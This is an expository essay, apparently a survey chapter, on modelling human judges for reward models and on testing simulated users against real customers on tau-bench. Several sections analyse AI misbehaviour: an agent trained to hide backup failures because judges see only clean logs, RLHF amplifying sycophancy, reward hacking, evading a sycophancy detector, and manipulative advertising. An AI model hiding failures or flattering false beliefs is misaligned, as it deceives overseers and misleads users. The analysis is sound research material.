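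After collecting data, the builder can plot a profile likelihood by fixing one parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time and recording how well the model fits. According to *A step towards digital operations* (2023), which models ultra-low-temperature freezers from temperature readings alone, a concentrated peak indicates that the data identify the parameter, while a flat curve means that different parameter sets fit about equally well.

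The travel company's release decision shows why this check is useful. The earlier calculation used B = 10 as the maximum number of questions a customer would answer. Suppose the company now wants to estimate both B and the patience parameter α from its logs. The current assistant asks three questions. Of 1,000 customers, 32 left after answering one, 57 left after two, and 911 answered all three.

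Both parameters are structurally identifiable. Among customers who leave early, the share who leave after one question is (1/2)^α, whatever B is, so perfect data would reveal α. The total share who leave early would then reveal B. With 1,000 customers, the profile for B looks like this:

| B | Best α for that B | Loss of log-likelihood | Correct bookings, current assistant | Correct bookings, new assistant |
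|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.72 | 0.7 | 59% | 53% |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0 | 59% | 61% |
| 12 | 1.36 | 0.2 | 59% | 66% |
| 15 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 59% | 70% |

An approximate 95% confidence interval includes every value with a loss below 1.92, so it includes all four. The company therefore can't tell from the logs whether the new assistant, which asks six questions, will do better or worse than the current one.

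If the company only collected more of the same logs, it would need nearly 3,000 customers to rule out B = 8 if the true value were 10. A trial of the six-question assistant could do this with about 100, because 65% of customers would answer all six questions if B were 10, compared with 55% if it were 8. The trial would also measure any extra annoyance the new questions cause.

Changing the experiment can also make a structurally hidden parameter identifiable, as response times and repeated questions did for the judges. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people who combine two ways of thinking. In this model, choices between two options don't reveal which one a person prefers. But adding a third option reveals the full ranking through the way it changes the relative odds of each pair.

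### Using a black box to choose the structure

All these checks assume that the builder knows which parts the model should have. When the builder is unsure, a flexible black-box fit can help decide. *Objective Model Selection for Identifying the Human Feedforward Response in Manual Control* (Drop, Pool and colleagues, 2017) presents a procedure for finding out whether people steering a vehicle respond directly to a visible target, as well as to their error.

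They first simulated operators with and without a direct response, adding 100 different samples of noise to each. They then fitted a large range of black-box models to every simulation and chose the one with the lowest score:

score = log V + c · d · log N / N

V is the mean squared error on held-out data, d is the number of parameters, N is the number of data points (1,024 here) and c sets the penalty for complexity. With c = 1, the formula is a form of BIC and accepts an extra parameter if it reduces the error by at least about 0.7%. This was too lenient, because in more than 20% of the simulations without a direct response, it selected a model that had one. Raising c to 3, which requires a reduction of about 2% per parameter, brought these false detections below 2%.

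When the simulated machine was harder to control, the stricter penalty created the opposite problem, and the procedure often missed a direct response that was present. A target moving in straight ramps produced only a brief burst of direct response at each change of direction. A curved path kept the response going for longer, which made it easier to detect. Drop and colleagues advise changing the task if no penalty works well.

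The researcher should run the procedure on people only after it works on simulated operators, and should use the same penalty. If the black-box model selected for real people differs substantially from the assumed operator, the researcher revises the assumption and starts again. A builder of simulated customers could run a similar check, for instance by simulating customers with and without a memory of earlier refusals and testing whether the planned logs contain enough information to distinguish them.

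### When the missing values matter

In the travel company's table, every row predicts 59% correct bookings for the current assistant. If the company only wants to forecast next month's bookings with that assistant, it can use any row, because non-identifiability is harmless for prediction under the same conditions. It becomes a problem when the company changes the number of questions, because the rows then give different predictions. A builder can check for this problem by calculating the prediction for every set of parameter values that fits the data, not just the best-fitting set.

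Questions about values are harder because there may be no experiment that settles them. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model in which this person wants to smoke may predict tomorrow's cigarettes as well as one in which smoking is a failure of self-control. A shopkeeper ordering stock can use either model, but an AI assistant deciding whether to suggest another pack needs to know which is right.

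The problem gets worse when the AI system can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The sales records could mean that the advertisements helped people get what they wanted or that the advertisements overrode what they wanted. The builder has to decide in advance which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and should state that decision where a reviewer can dispute it.

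## Building a reward model

Developers collect comparisons from judges, assume a rule for how judges choose, fit a score to the choices, and then train an AI system to earn high scores. Each of these steps combines assumptions with data:

| Step | What the builder fixes | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Collect comparisons | Which answers judges compare and what they can see | The choices |
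| Assume a choice rule | The formula that links scores to choices | Usually nothing |
| Fit the score | The pretrained network to start from | The score of each answer |
| Optimise an AI system | The starting system and the penalty for moving away from it | The system's new behaviour |

Builders use comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. Careful collection can also remove some biases, even when builders have no theory of those biases. Suppose judges favour the answer on the left as if its score were 0.5 higher. If a new system's answers always appear on the left, an answer that is really 0.3 worse will look 0.2 better. If the order is random, the same answer wins only about 43% of its comparisons and is correctly ranked as worse.

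In the simplest version, the output layer computes the score as a weighted sum of a long list of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). Training sets the weights and usually adjusts the rest of the network as well.

The last step maximises this quantity:

average score − (1/w) · KL(new system ‖ starting system)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new system's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting system. The number w is the optimisation pressure, and a higher w means a weaker penalty for moving. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(w · score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The penalty limits how far the system can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

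### What a wrong choice rule does

Some mistakes in the choice rule do little damage. Suppose judges answer 10% of comparisons at random and the builder's formula ignores this. A true gap of 1 between two scores is then estimated as 0.89, and a true gap of 3 as 2.28. The gaps shrink unevenly, but the better answer still gets the higher score.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes are harmless in this sense. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from a series of actions instead of from comparisons. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and covers the three rules that researchers use most:

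| Assumed rule | Mistakes that still reveal the best plan | Mistakes that still rank all plans correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People always take a best action | None | None |
| Better actions are exponentially more likely (Boltzmann rationality) | Any, if the best actions remain the most likely | A wrong noise level |
| People maximise reward while acting as randomly as they can (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

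With two options, Boltzmann rationality is the Bradley-Terry formula with a consistency parameter, β, that sets the noise level. The middle column suggests a test for comparisons too, which is whether judges choose the better answer more often than the worse one. If they do, noise that the formula doesn't describe is tolerable. Errors are serious when they lead judges to choose the worse answer more often.

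With any of the three rules, a wrong discount rate, which is how much less people value a reward for arriving later, leads to wrong reward estimates. Suppose a person can have 100 now or 108 next year and values next year's reward at 92% of its size. The later reward is worth 99.4 to them, so they slightly prefer 100 now. An observer who assumes 90% would infer from the same slight preference that the later reward has a value of 110.4, since 90% of 110.4 is 99.4. If an assistant then plans with 110.4 and the correct 92%, it will make the person wait, because 110.4 × 0.92 is 101.6, which is more than 100.

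A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the size of such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. For the standard rules, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate makes it impossible to guarantee a result below 0.5 on this scale. The same holds for errors about what actions lead to. People with almost opposite rewards can also behave almost identically. One reason is that someone who barely cares about an outcome acts almost the same whether they mildly want it or mildly want to avoid it. Getting that person's preference backwards might do them little harm, but the scale ignores how much they care.

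Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first prove a similar worst case, in which an almost exactly right human model leads to a badly wrong reward. This case requires the person to have a quirk at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. They also find a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

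Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on 10 people who steered a simulated lunar lander. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers fitted a model to this behaviour and blended it with a near-perfect pilot to get a series of assumed models ranging from wrong to right. The reward error fell steadily as the assumed model improved. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. A score for written answers can go wrong in many more ways.

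Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, since two reward functions can have very similar parameters and still recommend opposite behaviour. They also consider log-concavity too opaque to rely on. Their objection to parameter distance is sound, but their results are worst cases and don't show how often large errors occur. A builder can investigate this for a particular project by simulating judges with a plausible bias, fitting the standard model to their choices and checking which answers it ranks in the wrong order.

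### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Learning a person's bias from data seems a natural way to avoid assuming the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around 14 × 14 grids containing seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to giving in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version.

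A neural network learned how these people turned rewards into plans. Because any behaviour fits any reward under some planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, the researchers had to add information. In one version the network first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In the other it started as an optimal planner and then learned the planner and the rewards together. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would earn by following the inferred rewards:

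| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes noisy planning | Learned from known rewards | Learned from an optimal start | Exact planner, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Noisy but unbiased | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Tempted and noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

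Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. Starting from an optimal planner was essential for the jointly trained version, which earned about 3% without it.

Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic. For perfect planners, an exact mathematical planner earned 98%, and they concluded that the network's approximations hurt performance more than its flexibility helped. Their full results support learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did very well for most people without noise but very badly for some noisy ones, and its average was well below that of both learned versions. Real people are noisy, so the average seems more relevant, though the experiment tested only simulated people.

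*Human irrationality* (2021) then found that assuming ordinary noisy rationality for a person with some other bias harmed reward inference far more than the differences between biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider. An observer who assumes foresight will conclude that the person values the small reward nearly as much. An attractive compromise is therefore for the builder to specify the likely kinds of bias and estimate the strength of each from data. Shah and colleagues also recommended a compromise between flexibility and known biases. The theory-writing system GeCCo could also search for the kinds of bias, but it was tested on predicting choices, not on recovering what people value.

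### Adding the strength of a preference

An ordinary comparison records which answer a judge preferred but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* also uses the strength of the preference, without assuming an exact formula for it. It sorts each judge's comparisons by a sign of that strength, such as how quickly the judge decided, and trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores follow the same order. Sorting each judge's comparisons separately keeps a generally slow reader from appearing to have weak preferences.

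Suppose a judge makes one choice quickly and another slowly. A model could assign the quick choice a gap of 1.7 and the slow one 0.5, or the other way round. Bradley-Terry gives the two choices the same joint probability in both cases, about 53%, so it can't tell these assignments apart. *ResponseRank* instead calculates the probability of the ranking "quick choice, slow choice, zero", where zero stands for no preference:

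P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) · e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

If the gap is s₁ = 1.7 for the quick choice and s₂ = 0.5 for the slow one, P is 0.42. Swapping the gaps lowers P to 0.17, so training favours giving the quick choice the larger gap. When a ranking contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a builder can mix comparisons with and without timing data.

In simulations, the method matched the ordinary model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. On real judgments of AI answers, the results depended on which sign of preference strength it used. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. Using agreement among the four raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the judges' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6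 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the workers also had to explain their choices and rate other qualities before submitting.

This is a good reason to measure agreement, which requires several judges for each pair. It also casts doubt on the drift-diffusion approach of Echenique and colleagues, which needs response times to reflect the decision itself. But agreement can be a misleading sign of how strong preferences are, because four people may split evenly when they hold strong opposing views.

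### Modelling what the judge could see

Judges often see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally models such judges and proves that training on their feedback can produce deceptive behaviour, because a judge may mistake the worse of two outcomes for the better one. It cites two other 2024 studies that found such behaviour in experiments where judges had a partial view or limited time.

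Suppose a company trains an agent to back up customer files. A finished backup has a true value of 2, a reported failure has a value of 0, and a hidden failure has a value of −1 because nobody knows to try again. The agent succeeds 70% of the time. Judges see only its log and assume that a log without errors means success, so they prefer a clean log to one with an error about 88% of the time. The reward model learns to give clean logs a reward of 2 and logs with errors a reward of 0.

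| Agent | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its failures | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hides its failures | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Training will push the agent towards hiding failures, even though the Bradley-Terry formula describes these judges' choices perfectly. Hiring a thousand more of them would not change this.

A judge-belief model adds a step between the outcome and the choice. It assumes that judges score a log by averaging the values of the outcomes they think it could represent:

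score of log = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the log) × value of outcome

If judges trust clean logs completely, the model attributes their score of 2 to finished backups. The value of a hidden failure remains undetermined, because no judge has knowingly rated one. The builder can ask judges about hidden failures directly or assume that they are no better than reported ones. If the training software can check whether the files exist and score the real outcome, hiding a failure no longer raises the score.

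The correction is only as accurate as the beliefs it assumes. If judges suspect that one clean log in five hides a failure, they will value a clean log at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. A builder who assumes that judges fully trust the logs would undervalue finished backups. Even a builder who knows about the suspicion can't recover both values from the 1.4, since a finished backup worth 1.5 and a hidden failure worth +1 would fit equally well. The simplest remedy here is to show judges the files. Belief models are most useful when that is impractical, such as when checking the work would take a judge days.

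### How a slight taste for agreement grows

Judges can also prefer the worse answer even when they see everything. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how preference training can increase this tendency.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting system agrees 20% of the time. Judges choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 62% of comparisons, which Bradley-Terry turns into a score gap of 0.5. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5w):

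| Optimisation pressure w | How often the system agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

A modest bias in the judges becomes a strong tendency in the system to agree with false beliefs. The increase also depends on the starting system, because if it never agreed with false beliefs, there would be no tendency to amplify.

When scores vary within each group, counting how often agreement wins is not enough to predict how optimisation will affect sycophancy. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds that agreement wins. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so light optimisation will reduce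 sycophancy. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse this effect and increase sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models. For each question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then used best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers from an AI system and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as their theory predicts. So preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy, and on most of these questions the reward model favoured correcting the user.

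They also suggest, but have not tested, that the bias will be worse when the same person writes a question and judges the answers, since that person may share the mistake. A builder could reduce this risk by having someone else judge the answers.

### Separate scores and written criteria

Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that scores agreement separately and subtracts a penalty from answers that endorse a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of exactly 0.5 keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that the best such penalty prevents agreement from increasing while changing the trained system as little as possible. They didn't train a system with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, including implied agreement, and the system may learn to evade the detector during optimisation.

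Builders can separate other qualities in the same way. MultiPref's workers recorded separately which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, so a builder could fit a score to each quality and combine the scores with stated weights. Suppose one answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for truthfulness, and another scores 1 for both. With equal weights, the second answer wins by 2 to 1. If truthfulness counts for only a fifth as much as helpfulness, the first wins by 1.8 to 1.2. A single score fitted to overall preferences contains a similar trade-off, but a reviewer can't see what it is or challenge it.

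A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict, often with reasons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that some developers train such models with explicit lists or trees of criteria, which add structure that anyone can read. How the model applies a criterion such as "the answer is respectful" is still learned, so the result is another grey box. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that evaluators with greater reasoning capacity were not necessarily more robust, so more elaborate reasoning may not make a reward model safer to optimise against.

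### Optimising too hard

Even if judges were unbiased, a reward model trained on limited data would contain errors, and optimising against it would favour answers that it scores too highly. Best-of-N sampling, for example, selects the answer with the highest score, which tends to reflect both high quality and a large overestimate. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

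Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could calculate true quality exactly. As a system moved away from its starting point, quality first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. Larger learned reward models led to higher quality. The survey reports that over-optimisation has since appeared across training methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, though each retraining helps less than the last.

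The 2022 study did not find a clear law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that the improvement in true quality can't exceed:

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the builder allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term inside the minimum sets the limit. If K is much larger than the logarithm of the amount of data, the extra divergence can't bring real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

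With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula shows how K should grow with the data, but it doesn't give an exact setting because p is unknown in practice.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Since ln M explained 99.0%, the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish sharply in both cases.

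The proof assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise between answers, and a correct theory of judges would help them do so. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to them, but the real networks in the experiment still showed the same diminishing returns.

### Would more data do better than a better theory?

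A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that builders should spend their money on data and larger networks. The scaling evidence partly supports this view. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier findings that larger reward models gave better results under optimisation, and that a system with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when trained directly on preferences. Neither improvement required a theory of how judges behave. The largest gain in the *ResponseRank* experiment also came from a richer kind of data, with only a light assumption about what agreement means.

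But the scaling experiments with gold models leave out the problem that a theory of judges is supposed to solve. The gold model's choices define what counts as good, so its judgments can be noisy but never wrong. More data and larger networks can bring a reward model closer to its judge's choices, which for human judges reflect a preference for clean logs and agreeable answers. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the bias towards agreement remains even with unlimited data and a score that can take any form. They also note that sycophancy tends to rise with model size.

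Richer networks face another limit when judges disagree. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers. In the pooled judgments, the first beats the second two times in three, the second beats the third as often, and the third beats the first as often. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A crude network may hide the problem by treating two of the answers as identical, while a richer one distinguishes all three but still can't fit the judgments.

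Dong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which extra detail reduces one kind of error and increases another. In tests on three datasets of human preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In their three-answer example, however, either network's best available prediction is 50% for every pair, so the extra detail neither helps nor hurts. In general, a flexible score trained on unlimited data could ignore any detail it didn't need. So the higher error with very detailed representations probably comes from limited data or imperfect fitting. The cycles will remain until the builder gives up the single score, for example by modelling groups of judges separately.

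A builder can find out which kind of error dominates by collecting a few hundred comparisons from careful judges who have plenty of time and full access to what the AI system did. The builder then trains reward models on increasing amounts of ordinary judgments and measures how often each model agrees with the careful judges. If agreement is still rising, more data or a larger network is probably the better way to spend money. If agreement has levelled off well below the rate at which careful judges agree with each other, the ordinary judges are probably making systematic mistakes, and the money should go towards showing them more of what the system did or modelling what they miss.

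## Testing simulated users against real people

A builder can test a simulated user by replacing it with real people. The AI agent and the tasks stay the same, so any consistent difference in the results should come from the users. The builder can then compare how the simulated and real users behaved, how often the agent succeeded with each group and how each group rated it. An airline deciding whether to release a booking agent mainly needs the success rates to match. If it also trains the agent on simulated customers, they need to behave like real customers too.

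The two main studies of this kind, both from 2026, used τ-bench, a customer-service test with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the user a written goal, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent gets the company's policies, a database of orders or bookings, and tools for changing the database. The user, normally a language model, chats with the agent until the request is settled. Software then checks whether the database exactly matches the expected state and whether the agent gave the user whatever information the task required.

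Xuhui Zhou and colleagues report the larger study in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

They summarise the results in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour. For each habit, such as politeness, the researchers calculate:

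score = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's average and H is the average for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

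| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8B | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (length, politeness, repetition) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| Information (how much, how early) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 19.5 |
| Clarification (doubt, certainty, questions) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 38.5 |
| Reaction to errors (frustration, blame, new plans) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 80.0 | 50.7 |
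| Outcomes (100 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 61.6 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 | 46.9 |

The "People" column compares groups of participants with one another, so it is a realistic target for a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but the index alone is not enough to choose a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom, yet its outcome score equalled the human one. It would be a poor choice for training an agent to handle real customers' manners, but possibly a good one for estimating how often this agent succeeds.

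The behaviour scores also compare only averages. If every simulated customer were polite in 15% of messages, the simulator would get nearly full marks for politeness, even if some real customers are always polite and others never are. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the whole range of behaviour instead. It reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and describes an attempt to narrow it by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

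### Customers who are too easy

In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, plus the order number if available, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, and the participant in eight. In an airline task, the agent pulled up reservations that didn't match the trip the customer had described. The participant refused the proposed changes and twice repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to one of the mismatched reservations.

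Zhou and colleagues describe such simulators as an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

More capable models aren't always more realistic customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. To make GPT-5-mini more realistic, the researchers told it on 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, which made it more like real people, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did and showed even less emotion than before.

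Simulated users can also rate agents more generously than real people do. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a question with only three possible answers. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

The automatic check in τ-bench can't replace people's ratings. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and considered 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The check may often be right about the conversations that failed it, since a customer can't see a wrong entry in the database. But a company that wants correct records and satisfied customers has to measure both.

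### Errors that an average hides

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on only the retail tasks. They first kept the agent fixed and changed the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 between two tests could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

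They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four tasks from a set of 18. The set had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the agent's success rate over five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. The formula for calibration error is:

calibration error = sum over levels of w · |success with people − success with simulated users|

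Here w is the share of human conversations at that level. The largest gaps for US participants were at two levels:

| Success with simulated users | Success with US participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |

If both levels have equal weight, the average error across them is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points. The average across all six levels was 15.1, so the other four gaps must average about 10. People did better than the simulated users at the first level and worse at the second, so these gaps partly cancel in the overall success rates, which differed by only about 5 points (45.2% with US participants and 50% with simulated users).

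Some of the 15.1 points probably come from the method. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), which puts the task in the 0% level. People will then appear to do better than the simulation, even if both behave identically. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by basing difficulty on the average over all the simulators. They also report a calibration error of 8.1 points between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* has no such baseline, so its errors are hard to judge in absolute terms.

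Its comparison between groups of participants is more informative, because the method was the same for all of them:

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 |

Much of the difference in calibration arises because the simulation predicts 50% for everyone, which is nearly right on average for the first group but 10.6 points too high for the second. When the levels have equal weight, the calibration error can't be smaller than this overall gap. So the simulator may not have misunderstood one dialect in particular. The agent served one group worse, and a single simulated customer couldn't show the difference.

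The difference in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

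Specifying the simulated user's identity in the prompt had mixed effects. Adding an Indian name and city reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same for Kenyan participants, with a Kenyan name and city, increased the error by 8.6 points.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than those with real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but 24.5% of those with real people. In most of the failures with real people, they blamed the user, for instance for a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it deal with confused customers.

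### Simulators trained on human text

The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested did badly, although training on human text might be expected to make a simulator less like a helpful assistant. UserLM-8B, which learned to write the human side of chat logs, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also put almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each message as people did. HumanLM, which learned to match the attitudes behind people's replies, had the lowest index of all 31 models.

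The agent succeeded less often with all four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. That is probably right, and it would make the added difficulty unrealistic, since real customers don't forget which side of the conversation they are on. A simulated customer has to pursue a specific goal with several conditions, and imitating chat logs or opinions gives a model little practice at that.

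Small size doesn't fully explain the low scores. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Qwen3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, scored 71.4 in *OdysSim* (2026). The *OdysSim* team, which shares members with Zhou's, trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator called OSIM-8B on a much wider range of human behaviour and simulation tasks. It scored 75.4 without training on this kind of customer service, and its reactions to errors almost matched people's.

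However, OSIM-8B's calibration error was 25.5 points, more than twice DeepSeek-V3.1's 11.9. The difference lowers OSIM-8B's index score by only 2.3 points, because outcomes count for a sixth of the total. A company that chose OSIM-8B for its high index score could badly misjudge how often its agent would succeed.

### Newer models

The 31 models in the March study included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested newer ones in October, along with a trained simulator of their own. They had no ratings from people, so they averaged the other five parts of the index:

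| Simulator | Five-part index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.8 | 8.1 |
| OSIM-8B | 80.4 | 13.5 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 80.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3 | 20.8 |

GPT-5.5 is hardly an improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose earlier scores give a five-part index of 76.4. The trained simulators now lead, and MIMESIS-9B reproduced people's success rates best. Its training, unlike OSIM-8B's, included customer-support scenarios, so τ-bench differed less from its training scenarios.

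*OdysSim* gives OSIM-8B a five-part index of 76.4, four points lower than here, and a calibration error nearly twice as large. A lead of a few points in one paper may therefore not hold in another.

Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time, exactly the figure Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2. If the newer study reused the older human conversations, its human and simulated results came from different agents. Some of the extra success with simulated customers (82.4% to 84.4% for the three general-purpose models) would then come from a better agent rather than easier customers.

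### Worse agents and other tasks

τ-bench doesn't show how a simulator reacts when the agent changes for the worse, which is the policy shift that defeated the amplifier model of pilots. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, designed an experiment for this. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling them, the researchers sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. Participants then went back through each conversation and reported how they had felt at every turn. On average, their frustration rose from 0.06 with the good assistant to 0.16 with the bad one.

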